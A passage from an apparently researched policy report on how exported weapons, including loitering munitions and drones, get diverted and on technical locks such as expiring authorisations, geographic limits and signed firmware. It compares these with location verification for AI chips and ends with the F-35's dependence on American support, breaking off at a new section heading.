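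The Pentagon opened an investigation after CNN's report. More than half a year later, CNN found that the situation seemed only to have got worse, according to a follow-up published by KVIA. Some of the evidence had been public since 2017, when a pro-Houthi television channel showed rebels driving a mine-resistant vehicle through Sanaa, the capital. The footage alone was reason to investigate, though establishing who had originally bought the vehicle would have required a serial number.

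### Capture, and the fall of a government

If an exported weapon is captured, its technology can reach the exporter's rivals. In May 2020 Tripoli's forces took a Libyan air base from Haftar and found a largely intact Pantsir, a Russian-made air defence system of a type that the UAE had supplied to him. An armed group moved it to another town, and after negotiations it went to a Tripoli airport under Turkish protection. The United States then acquired it through a programme for studying foreign weapons and flew it out of Libya, which the UN panel counted as another breach of the embargo. A rival could obtain an exported drone's sensors or target recognition software in the same way.

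Afghanistan's Western-backed government lost far more equipment in August 2021, when it collapsed and the Taliban took power. The United States had given Afghan forces aircraft, vehicles and weapons. The usual ban on retransfer had almost no effect once the government that had accepted it was gone.

The Pentagon's inspector general valued the equipment the Taliban seized in Afghanistan after the U.S. withdrawal at about $7.1 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *In Afghanistan $7.1B in planes, trucks, weapons seized by Taliban since withdrawal* (2022). This included $4.1 billion in ground vehicles and $923 million in aircraft. The Washington Times (2022) also reports $511 million in weapons.

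These figures probably overstate what the Taliban could use, because they are based on what the Afghan government held when it fell. American forces had disabled some of the aircraft during the evacuation (Moore, *US left $7B in weapons, equipment behind*). The Taliban did learn to operate some of the equipment, including aircraft (Ware, *Taliban has learned to use some US helicopters, planes left in Afghanistan*).

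American officials knew about this loss from their own records and didn't have to identify fragments, but finding out what happened to the equipment afterwards was much harder. The US special inspector general for Afghanistan could not inspect any of it after the collapse. The inspector general's final report said that equipment and facilities left behind had become the core of the Taliban's security forces, according to Fox News' *Analyst highlights warning signs, threat posed from Afghanistan evacuation*.

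In January 2021, a watchdog warned that the Afghan air force would fail without American support, partly because it could not maintain its aircraft without American contractors, according to WHYY's *Watchdog warned months before U.S. pullout Afghanistan's air force would collapse*. The lack of contractors presumably also limited what the Taliban could do with the aircraft they seized. A group that seized loitering munitions would be much less limited, because a munition that sits in a sealed container until launch needs little maintenance.

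The collapse of the buyer's government may be worse than theft in another way. In the invented sale, a thief who steals 50 of the munitions may have no way to launch them, but a successor government could get the munitions along with the 20 control stations, the manuals and perhaps some of the trained crews.

### Buying parts on the open market

A group that can't get a military drone may be able to buy a civilian one. The UN panel found a Mugin 4450, a commercially available Chinese drone, in Libya but could not establish who had supplied or used it. The panel also traced a shipment of more than 500 civilian off-road vehicles, suitable for mounting guns, to Haftar's forces. It concluded that the shipping company could not reasonably have known that carrying them would break the embargo. Exporters and carriers of civilian drones have the same difficulty knowing whether a shipment would break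 an embargo.

Components are even harder to control than complete drones. Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone, contains commercial electronics from several countries. Russia began using it against Ukraine in 2022 and has since built its own version, the Geran-2. Conflict Armament Research examined Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine and found that American companies had made most of the electronic components it documented, while European and Asian companies had made others. The components included processors and satellite navigation parts, which also have civilian uses.

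The manufacturer of such a part usually sells it to a distributor. The distributor may sell it to a trading company in another country, such as China, Turkey or the UAE, which sells it to a buyer for the drone factory. The distributor or trader may have promised not to re-export to Iran or Russia, but governments do not normally sign end-use certificates for cheap chips. Many of these parts also need no export licence for most destinations.

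Investigators can read the markings on a chip and ask its maker which customer received that batch. The maker may be able to identify the first distributor but not the traders who handled the chip afterward. A chip may also have spent years in a warehouse, so finding it in a new drone does not prove that somebody recently evaded sanctions. The maker's name on a part is therefore weak evidence that the maker did anything wrong.

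Western governments responded by sanctioning traders. They also drew up a shared list of the parts Russia most needed for its weapons and urged companies to check buyers of these parts more carefully. Russia still expanded production of its version of the Shahed. The restrictions may have made the drones more expensive or less reliable, but they did not cut off the supply.

### Copying a design

A state that obtains a single weapon, or even one of its parts, can copy it and make more. Conflict Armament Research traced the design of the Shahed-136's engine to a German engine that Iran had acquired years earlier. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and later displayed aircraft of much the same shape. The similar shape does not prove that Iran reproduced the sensors or software, which would be harder to copy than the airframe.

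The equipment passed on in Yemen might also have been copied. A Houthi official told CNN that Iran had obtained one of the American mine-resistant vehicles and could reverse engineer it, but this does not establish that Iran built a copy.

Licensed production, which the original company agrees to, can also spread a design beyond the first buyer. The UN panel found armoured vehicles in Libya that Egypt had built under licence from an American company and then supplied to Haftar's forces. A licence agreement for a drone would need its own limits on who may receive the finished aircraft.

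An inspector cannot find a copy by checking the original seller's serial numbers, because the seller did not make it. The seller also has no contract with whoever buys the copy. The copy would include any technical lock from the original only if the copier reproduced it, and the copier would have little reason to.

### Which routes are documented for drones?

The evidence for each route varies a good deal between drones and other weapons.

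| Route | Evidence for drones | Evidence for other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate retransfer by a government | Fairly strong that the UAE sent Chinese drones to Libya, but China's consent and the identity of the crews are unclear | Strong in Yemen; good for Chinese howitzers in Sudan, though the UAE denies it |
| Capture | The American RQ-170 in Iran | The Pantsir in Libya and armoured vehicles in Yemen |
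| Collapse of the recipient | Little | Strong in Afghanistan |
| Purchase on the open market | Strong for electronic parts; one commercial drone in Libya | Off-road vehicles in Libya |
| Copying | Strong for an engine design, weaker for whole aircraft | Only a possibility for the American vehicles from Yemen |

None of these cases documents the diversion of software that lets a weapon select its own targets. Such diversion may be rare, but investigators would also struggle to recognise it. They can photograph a stolen munition or a copied engine, but copying a program leaves the original in place, and the copy may run on hardware that looks nothing like the seller's.

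The routes also call for different precautions. Refusing a risky buyer or requiring consent for retransfer may stop a government from giving drones away, but these measures do little to prevent capture. That depends more on where the buyer deploys the weapons and whether its troops can destroy them in a retreat. To control the spread of parts, the exporter has to monitor distributors rather than foreign armies.

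### Why the cases give no rate of diversion

Investigators can report only the diversions they find, and the people moving the weapons try to hide them, so the number of known cases does not measure how often exports are diverted.

Jordan, Turkey and the UAE either did not answer the Libya panel's questions about arms supplies or gave few details. Ships' crews stacked containers to hide the cargo, and either unloaded at night or paused during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph the ports. One airline had a flight-tracking website hide its aircraft from the public, and one cargo plane had three operators and was registered in three countries within 18 months.

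Some of the panel's best evidence came by luck, after Italian authorities seized a cargo ship in Genoa in February 2020. Three crew members described how the ship had carried military vehicles and explosives from Turkey to Tripoli, and the panel obtained photographs the crew had taken on board. Without the seizure, the panel would still have had the ship's suspicious route and some port records, but would have known much less about the cargo.

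Some weapons are also easier to trace than others. The Blue Arrow missile and the AH-4 howitzer pointed towards the UAE because so few countries had them. A common rifle or a widely exported drone can probably be traced only if investigators can read its serial number and the exporter agrees to look it up. The record therefore probably overrepresents distinctive weapons in wars that UN panels, journalists and people with phones document.

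Suppose two buyers each give 100 loitering munitions to a different militia without permission. The first militia fires all 100 in a war that the UN is investigating, and investigators recover identifiable fragments from one in ten. The second militia keeps its munitions in a warehouse. The public record would contain ten diverted munitions from the first buyer and none from the second, although each buyer had diverted 100.

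To estimate how often weapons reach users they were not sold to, an exporter would need to know how many it had delivered, pick some at random and find out where each one was. The official audits of American monitoring started with lists of delivered weapons but did not go on to find out where each weapon was.

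## What technical locks could be built in, and what does each need to work?

A technical lock could stop a stolen or altered weapon with no official nearby, whereas a promise depends on the buyer keeping it and an inspection depends on officials getting into the depot. But each lock needs something else to work, such as a secret number, an accurate clock or a radio link, and whoever holds the weapon may be able to interfere with that support. A lock can also stop a lawful crew from firing. If the support is missing, a lock that fails open lets the weapon keep working, which puts the people a thief might attack at risk. A lock that fails closed stops the weapon, which puts the buyer's soldiers at risk.

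Few details of locks on exported drones are public. The best-documented examples protect nuclear weapons and AI chips.

| Lock | What it relies on | What it can answer | If that support fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock code | A secret code, intact hardware | Theft and capture | A lost code stops the lawful crew, and a leaked one lets anybody in |
| Kill command | A radio link, a secret key, intact hardware, somebody who knows the weapon is gone | Theft, capture, the buyer's collapse, retransfer the seller has discovered | The weapon keeps working |
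| Expiring authorisation | A trusted clock, a secret key, an occasional link | Theft, capture and collapse, even if nobody has noticed the loss | Missed renewals stop lawful weapons, and a wrong clock can end a permission early or never |
| Geographic limit | The weapon's true position | Movement into a forbidden area | The weapon works everywhere or nowhere, depending on the design |
| Signed firmware with secure start-up | The maker's secret key, intact hardware | Altered software, including removal of the other locks | Any software can run |
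| Tamper response | Working sensors and power | Study or copying after capture | An intrusion goes unnoticed, or a false alarm ruins a good weapon |
| Remote attestation | A secret key inside the weapon, intact hardware, a link or cable | Altered software in the buyer's own stock | The report is missing or worthless |

### Unlock codes

The oldest model is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) writes that it guards against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. Allies were the original reason for the lock, because American nuclear bombs were then on European runways under aircraft with German or Turkish pilots. At one airfield, visiting American inspectors found that the only sign of US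 control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

The lock prevents the crew from arming the weapon until a higher authority sends the code. Early versions were combination locks with three or four digits. Later ones take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so that tampering with it should leave the weapon useless until the factory rebuilds it.

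The American military resisted these locks at first, then accepted them partly because a locked weapon was safer to move out of its bunker in a crisis. Installation was still slow. In 1974, when two NATO members quarrelled, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons had no lock. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks. The unlock code at American missile silos was reportedly eight zeros for a time, which suggests the people responsible cared more about launching quickly than about the lock.

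Nuclear weapons are unusually well suited to unlock codes. There are few of them, their owner guards them closely, and nobody may use one without an order from the top, so the code can be sent with the order. Codes are harder to use with loitering munitions, because a crew may have only minutes to act and a code known to thousands of soldiers will not stay secret for long.

Putting a secret key in the control station would be more practical. Each munition in the invented sale could accept a launch order only from one of the 20 stations, which would use its key to prove its identity. A thief without a station could not launch the munitions, but a militia or successor regime that obtained both could.

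### Kill commands and expiring permissions

A kill command is a coded radio message that disables a weapon. The weapon's receiver checks that the message is genuine and then shuts down something essential. The command works only if the weapon receives it, so jamming, distance or a broken receiver leaves the weapon usable.

Someone also has to know that the weapon is missing and decide to send the command, which may be a bigger obstacle than the radio. The slow loss reports from Ukraine suggest that a thief could have most of a year to use a weapon before anyone in Washington read about the loss.

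An expiring authorisation avoids this problem because the weapon stops unless somebody acts. It normally uses a digital signature, which involves two linked numbers. The seller keeps the private key, which can sign a message, and every weapon contains the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. In the invented sale, a renewal might work as follows:

1. The buyer's depot sends the seller a list of the munitions it has on hand.
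2. The seller writes a short message for each, stating its serial number and the last day on which it may operate, and signs the message with the private key.
3. The depot passes the message to the munition over a cable or a short-range radio.
4. The munition checks the signature and the serial number, then stores the new date.
5. At launch, the munition compares the date with its clock and refuses to fly if the permission has run out.

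A munition stolen from its depot gets no more renewals and eventually stops working, even if nobody has noticed the theft. The same happens if the munition is captured, or if the buyer's government collapses and the seller stops issuing permissions.

Deliberate retransfer is harder to stop. A government that lends munitions to a militia can keep reporting them as its own and pass the renewals on to the militia. If the UAE's Chinese drones had needed monthly permissions, the UAE could presumably have kept renewing them in Libya. To prevent this, the seller would have to find out about the transfer by other means, or refuse to renew without evidence of where each weapon is.

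The clock is another weakness, because a munition may spend years in a sealed container and its battery may run down. A count of uses can partly replace it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to control AI chips, describes a design in which each chip holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A control station could likewise hold an allowance of ten launches, which the seller tops up on request. Someone who seized all 20 stations could then launch at most 200 munitions. The allowance would survive a blackout, but it would also never expire, so the last launch could come years later.

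### How long should a permission last?

Suppose each of the 1,000 munitions needs a permission that lasts 30 days. How well this lock works depends on how often the depot renews the permission.

If the depot renews every munition daily, each always has 29 or 30 days left before it stops working. A stolen munition therefore works for up to 30 more days. If jamming or a broken cable cuts the depot off from the seller for ten days, every lawful munition still works and has at least 19 days left.

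If the depot instead renews each munition's permission only when it runs out, and the expiry dates are spread evenly through the month, a stolen munition could have 29 days left or only one. On average it would keep working for 15 days, half as long as before. But about 33 permissions run out every day, so by the end of the same ten-day blackout the buyer can't use about 333 munitions, a third of the lawful stock. They work again once the link returns, which may be too late for the unit that needed them.

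Suppose a permission lasts *T* days, the depot renews it every *R* days, and a blackout lasts *B* days. At a random moment, a munition's permission has between *T* − *R* and *T* days left.

- A diverted munition works for *T* − *R*/2 days on average, and for *T* days at most.
- A blackout stops no lawful munition if *B* is no longer than *T* − *R*.
- A longer blackout stops a share of the stock equal to (*B* − *T* + *R*)/*R*, which reaches the whole stock when *B* equals *T*.

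With *T* and *R* both at 30 and *B* at 10, the share is 10/30, or a third, as before.

The formulas also show that, where frequent renewal is possible, it works better than waiting for a permission to expire. An 11-day permission that the depot renews daily does better on both measures.

| Length of permission | Renewal | How long a diverted munition works | Lawful munitions a 10-day blackout stops |
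|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Daily | 29 to 30 days | None |
| 30 days | On expiry, staggered | 0 to 30 days, 15 on average | About 333 of 1,000 |
| 11 days | Daily | 10 to 11 days | None |

No renewal schedule removes this trade-off. If the exporter guarantees that a blackout of *B* days will stop no lawful munition, then every diverted munition will also work for at least *B* days after its renewals stop. The lock can detect only whether a renewal arrives, so it cannot distinguish a stolen munition from one in a depot with a broken link.

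Daily renewal requires each munition to have power and a connection, which is awkward for a weapon that soldiers store sealed in a crate. Units that have already carried munitions to the front will miss renewals. The buyer could ask for longer permissions in wartime, but that is also when the enemy is most likely to capture weapons.

Thieves who act quickly can also use the weapons before the permission expires. A militia that steals 100 munitions and fires five a day will use them all in 20 days, well within a 30-day permission. An 11-day permission would leave about half of them unusable. Expiry dates therefore protect better against stockpiling and the loss of reusable equipment, such as control stations, than against a group that is already fighting.

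### What autonomy changes

Autonomy weakens kill commands, because a munition that flies without a radio link cannot receive them. But an autonomous munition, unlike an old rocket launcher, has a capable onboard computer that can store an expiry date and check it before every launch without an outside signal. The missing link matters less for controlling diversion, since the flight is short and the useful time to refuse is before take-off. An expiry date cannot call off an attack that has gone wrong.

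Units that fight under heavy jamming may be out of contact for weeks, unable to renew a weapon's permission. Buyers of autonomous munitions, which can work without a link, therefore have good reason to demand long permissions and will be the buyers who most want to avoid renewals. But a longer permission also gives a thief just as long to use a stolen weapon.

A partial lock might ease this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes expiring permissions for AI chips, which it calls offline licensing. In one version that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has run out falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. A munition with an expired permission could similarly lose its autonomous mode but still fly under a crew's control, except where jamming prevents that control.

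### Geographic limits

A geographic limit compares the weapon's position with a stored map and blocks it outside the permitted area. This lock most directly addresses an exporter's concern about where a weapon goes. If British tanks had carried such a limit, Indonesia could not have driven them to Aceh without asking Britain or defeating the lock. In the invented sale, the seller could draw the permitted area to exclude the neighbour at war.

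A geographic lock needs the weapon's true position, but armies routinely jam or falsify satellite navigation signals. Designers must therefore decide whether a munition will still work when it cannot establish where it is. Disabling it would let an enemy easily stop the buyer's munitions by jamming, while letting it work would make the lock ineffective where fighting is heaviest. Some munitions can also navigate by matching camera images with stored maps. These could probably check their position against a border without satellites, though less reliably over featureless ground.

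A geographic limit is also a crude test of lawful use. A country under attack may legally strike launch sites across the border, but a limit the seller set in peacetime would prevent this. Within the permitted area, the limit does not restrict what the munition hits. It also does little to stop a thief who wants to use the munition in the buyer's own country.

### Protecting the software

An expiry date or a permitted area is set in software, so it offers little protection if the holder can load different software. Signed firmware is meant to prevent that. The maker signs each version of the weapon's built-in software with a private key, and the hardware contains the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. At start-up, a small fixed program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on until the system is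 running. If any check fails, the weapon does not start. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already works this way, with keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip.

Software signing depends on the maker's private key. Anyone who steals the key can sign any software, and the maker may be unable to replace the public key in weapons already delivered. If the maker goes out of business, the buyer may be unable to get even a safety fix. A valid signature shows only who approved the software, which may still contain mistakes.

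The seller has to decide how much of the software the signature should cover. The buyer will want to add target patterns as its enemy brings in new vehicles. If the signature covers only the main program, the buyer can add any pattern without approval, including one for civilian trucks. If it also covers the patterns, the buyer must send each new list to the seller and wait for approval, which shows the seller whom the buyer expects to fight.

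Remote attestation lets an inspector find out what software a weapon is running. The weapon's hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software as it starts. The inspector sends a fresh random number, and the hardware uses a private key stored inside it to sign both the number and the fingerprint. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. The random number prevents the holder from replaying an old report made when the weapon ran approved software. Inspectors could also do this over a cable at a depot to catch software changes that their counts miss.

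Attestation would still not detect a change of setting. If the approved software includes both a crew-confirmed mode and an autonomous one, its fingerprint is the same whichever mode the crew selects. Unlike an expiring authorisation, attestation also needs a private key inside the device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper on AI chips, treats extraction of such a key as the main security problem, because another chip could then impersonate the original.

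Tamper response is supposed to protect such keys. Sensors or a sealed enclosure detect an attempt to open the device, which then erases its secrets or permanently disables itself. One design in Ansari's survey does this by blowing microscopic fuses. In a weapon, tamper response could protect sensors and target recognition software after capture. The United States, for example, obtained an intact Russian-made air defence system from Libya. But dropping a weapon, storing it in the cold or opening it for repairs could also trigger the tamper sensors and permanently disable a working weapon. A tamper sensor with a dead battery may fail to detect a real attack.

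Ansari argues that controls on AI chips should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That standard is sensible for a buyer who expects inspectors back next year and wants more weapons. It offers no protection against a militia, which faces no inspections and so has no reason to leave the seal intact.

The record of commercial hardware is another reason for modest expectations. Researchers repeatedly found flaws in SGX, a feature of Intel processors meant to protect software even from the computer's owner. Ansari warns that security demonstrated in data centres may not work on small devices in the field, where a weapon would need it.

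### Zittrain's case for kill switches

The best-known proposal for locks on exported arms is Jonathan Zittrain's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American after Islamic State (ISIS) took the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. The group captured enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including helicopters and Abrams tanks, and used some of it to seize the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. Zittrain, a law professor, asked why such equipment had no remote lock when an iPhone did.

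Zittrain used "kill switch" broadly. The simplest version was an authorisation that expires. A tank or missile with onboard electronics would work past a certain date only if it received a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewals would be automatic unless, for example, somebody had stolen the weapon. Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons* briefly describes a version in which the owning country signs a code every six months or so and a soldier can enter it by hand.

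A six-month permission would probably have been too long at Mosul. ISIS took the Mosul Dam on 7 August, 58 days after it took the city. If the Iraqi army had renewed each vehicle's permission as it expired, with the expiry dates staggered, only about a third of the captured vehicles would have stopped by then. A 30-day permission would have stopped all of them, provided that the locks held and ISIS had captured no means of renewing the permissions.

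Locks that need a remote signal are hard to use on a battlefield, which has few phone masts. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain pointed out that some military hardware, such as remotely piloted drones, already depends on contact with a base perhaps thousands of miles away. This answers the problem well for large drones but less convincingly for tanks, and it does not help with munitions that armies buy because they need no contact.

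Who holds the switch matters as much as how it works. Zittrain thought it simplest to give it to the original recipient. This could have worked at Mosul, because the Iraqi government survived the loss of the city and wanted the equipment disabled. It would have failed in Afghanistan in 2021, because the Taliban took over the ministries along with the weapons. The lock also does not stop a recipient that holds the switch from misusing the weapons or giving them to an ally.

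A more radical option is for the supplier to keep the switch, so that it can disable the weapons if the buyer collapses or is found to have retransferred them. Zittrain said this would turn weapons into a service. He expected many buyers to go elsewhere, though some might find that only the United States was willing to sell to them. Ansari thinks the political objection to disabling chips remotely is more serious than the technical one, because many states will not accept that a foreign government can switch off what they have bought.

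The United Nations Security Council could also control the switch, which would work only after a vote. Zittrain accepted that vetoes would usually prevent this, but thought it possible against a group such as ISIS, which all the Council's members opposed. Some proposals for AI chips also require approval from several governments. Sharing control makes abuse by one state less likely, but it is slow, and a captured munition may be gone within days.

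Zittrain called for serious consideration of the idea but warned that a switch might fail when its owner needed it, or that an enemy might hack it and disable an army's weapons. He noted that tanks start without a key because crews in battle lose keys. An attack on the switch could be far worse than a lost key, since one stolen digital key might disable a whole fleet. Giving every weapon its own digital key would limit the damage from a single captured weapon, but not from a break-in at the office that holds all the keys.

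### Launch controls for shoulder-fired missiles

Governments have already agreed on the principle of technical locks for one type of portable weapon, the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, which is easy to hide and can bring down an airliner. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted guidance on exporting these missiles in 2000 and amended it in 2003 and 2007 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018).

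It commits producer countries to adding technical performance or launch control features to newly designed missiles "as such technologies become available to them". The features should prevent unauthorised use without making the missile less effective for its lawful user.

The terms are weak because they set no deadline, let each producer judge when a technology has become available, and exempt the thousands of missiles already in depots. The condition about effectiveness is also hard to meet strictly, because almost any lock that can stop a thief from using a missile will occasionally stop a soldier too. A producer that does not want to add locks can therefore always cite this condition. Still, the guidance shows that exporting states, including the United States and Russia, would accept the idea of locks for a weapon they all feared.

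The same guidance includes a simpler measure that needs no clock, code or radio. Where the design permits, the buyer should store shoulder-fired missiles apart from their gripstocks, the separate mechanisms needed to fire them, and move the two in separate containers. The storage sites should be far enough apart that a break-in at one does not endanger the other. The buyer should normally bring missiles and gripstocks together only for training, testing or the defence of important sites, or when fighting is imminent.

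The seller in the invented sale could ask the buyer to keep munitions and control stations apart in the same way, which would also make the stations' secret keys more useful. But this separation depends on the buyer's discipline and ends when war begins. There may also be little to keep apart if one soldier can launch the munition from a tube with a tablet computer.

### Location checks on AI chips

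The most active work on locks now concerns AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, but many are smuggled in. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Chips reach their users through server makers, distributors and resellers, much like the electronic parts in Iranian drones.

Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to check where a chip is: inspector visits, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspector visits and a kind of geolocation that times a signal to the chip and back met all four criteria.

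The timing method works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a trusted server within that time, it can be at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location. Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, never nearer, so a smuggled chip cannot pass the check by answering slowly. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the idea, found the method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

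The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. They still recommended visits as a follow-up and acknowledged that timing has serious limitations. Timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot reveal who is using a chip, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

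Companies have begun to use location checks. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the chips' identity and location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports attestation only on its newer chips and gave no start date for the requirement.

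Congress may make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply under the draft: inspections, company attestations or signal timing. The chip industry's trade association called tracking "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do it. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would give companies up to a year after the act became law to adopt a mechanism that was feasible at that point. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, which is also a weakness of the American visits to weapons depots.

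The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a group of chip measures.

The bill would not disable any chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geographic lock. The group describes this as a ban on such features, but the quoted clause does not prohibit them. A June version from the House Rules Committee (2026) would let officials demand a report if a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, or if there was evidence of tampering.

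Even a lock that only reports can create risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the mechanisms the act would require could give attackers a way in. Similarly, a weapon that regularly signals its location could reveal its depot to an enemy.

A reporting lock might still suit weapons in storage. If each control station in the invented sale had to check in weekly from its depot, the seller would have reason to ask about any station that went silent, and a broken cable would not cost a crew a working weapon. The check-ins would give early warning of a missing station but would not stop anyone from using it.

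Less is probably possible with munitions than the chip proposals suggest. An AI chip sits in one building for years with constant power and a fast network connection, while a munition is stored unpowered in a crate and then moved to a place where the enemy jams radio signals. A false alarm costs a chip's owner money, but with a munition it may lead to deaths. Signal timing would be of little use at the front, and an error of 20 miles could put a munition on the wrong side of a border. Even for chips, Ansari rates built-in off-switches as still needing research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

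### What possession changes

All of these locks share a weakness: the person they are meant to stop may have the weapon. A government that has captured a munition can work on it in a laboratory for years and start again with another if the first one breaks. Its tools will improve in that time, while the lock stays as it was when delivered unless the seller can still update it.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, likewise warn that somebody with physical access to an AI chip could extract the secret keys on which location checks rely. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. This may make impersonation harder, but small tests do not establish how well the method would hold up against a determined state.

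A lock's value therefore depends on who has the weapon. Even a fairly simple lock may stop a thief who wants to sell munitions quickly or a militia with no engineers, and black-market buyers will pay less for a weapon that might soon stop working. A state with an electronics industry can probably defeat most locks eventually, and may then share the result with its allies. If every munition relies on the same secret, defeating the lock on one could unlock them all, which is a strong argument for giving each munition its own key. A state that only wants to copy the design doesn't need to get the captured weapon working again.

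Zittrain warned that governments may trust the locks and approve sales they would otherwise have refused. If the locks then prove easy to bypass, more weapons will be in circulation than if locks had never been invented. An exporter can guard against this by first asking whether it would sell the munitions to the same buyer without a lock.

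## What has happened when suppliers cut off or restricted equipment already delivered?

Suppliers have restricted equipment that foreign users already held several times, more often by withdrawing a service the equipment needed than by triggering a built-in lock. The clearest recent cases affected Ukraine during disputes with Washington, and they gave other buyers good reason to distrust locks. Buyers had been arguing about the danger of being cut off since at least March 2025, mostly over a fighter jet that probably has no such lock.

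### The F-35's rumoured kill switch

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter with 19 foreign partners or customers. After President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers in several European countries suggested that the United States could switch off the F-35s it had sold. Belgium's chief of defence said he had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said "there is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’*. *The F-35 Advantage*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists similar statements from other governments, including the Czech government.

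These officials and companies had all sold the jet or chosen to buy it, so they had reasons to be reassuring. But TWZ, a military news site quite critical of the programme, found no evidence of a switch either. The rumour is probably false, and it matters less than it seems because the United States could make most foreign F-35s nearly useless by ending its support.

### What F-35 owners depend on

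An F-35 carries a mission data file, a library of the radars and missiles it may meet. The jet uses the file to identify threats and plot a route on which they are least likely to detect it. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) quotes the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, who says the file needs rapid and frequent updates in a war. Foreign owners pay for the updates, but the work takes place in the United States, and American policy forbids them to run independent tests elsewhere. Britain asked for its own laboratory, and Sweetman says the United States finally refused in 2009.

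Owners load the files through ALIS, an American-run network that also handles maintenance records and parts orders. The Pentagon is replacing it with a network called ODIN. The Aviationist points out that neither network connects to the jet's controls, so cutting off access could not bring down an aircraft in flight.

The supply of parts is another weak point. Lockheed Martin kept important data rights, which limits the repairs owners can do themselves. Many electronic units come sealed, and owners have to send them back to designated facilities. Even US Air Force officials regret not obtaining the data rights, because the lack of them has slowed repairs, according to Losey (2025), in *Allvin*. Some of the dependence therefore comes from a company protecting its business rather than a government seeking power over its allies.

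A cut-off would probably take effect in two stages. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that jets without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. In a war, the mission data would start going out of date once the enemy moved or altered its radars, perhaps within days. The shortage of parts would take longer to matter, and TWZ says only that the jets would become unusable "soon enough".

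Suppose an air force has 40 F-35s and can't get spare parts, and that each month a tenth of the jets still flying are grounded as a result (an invented rate). About 21 would still fly after six months, and about 11 after a year. Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded jets. A country at peace might therefore have time to negotiate, but a country under attack would not.

Israel is the only buyer known to have avoided much of this. It negotiated the right to operate outside the American network, install its own software and do major maintenance itself. It still needs parts from abroad, so it could not fly its jets indefinitely without help.

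In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that an owner could make it accept software the supplier had not approved. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, notes that Tuinman gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively. Trevithick objects that new software would not provide spare parts, and that the Dutch would still have to produce their own mission data. Jailbreaking could also provoke the United States to end any support it was still giving. Tuinman still favoured the F-35, which he thought better than other fighters even without updates.

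No owner has lost American support for F-35s already in service, so these predictions are untested. The nearest case is Turkey, which the United States expelled from the programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian air defence missiles. Turkey had paid for jets and parts it never received.

### Altered launchers and a week without intelligence

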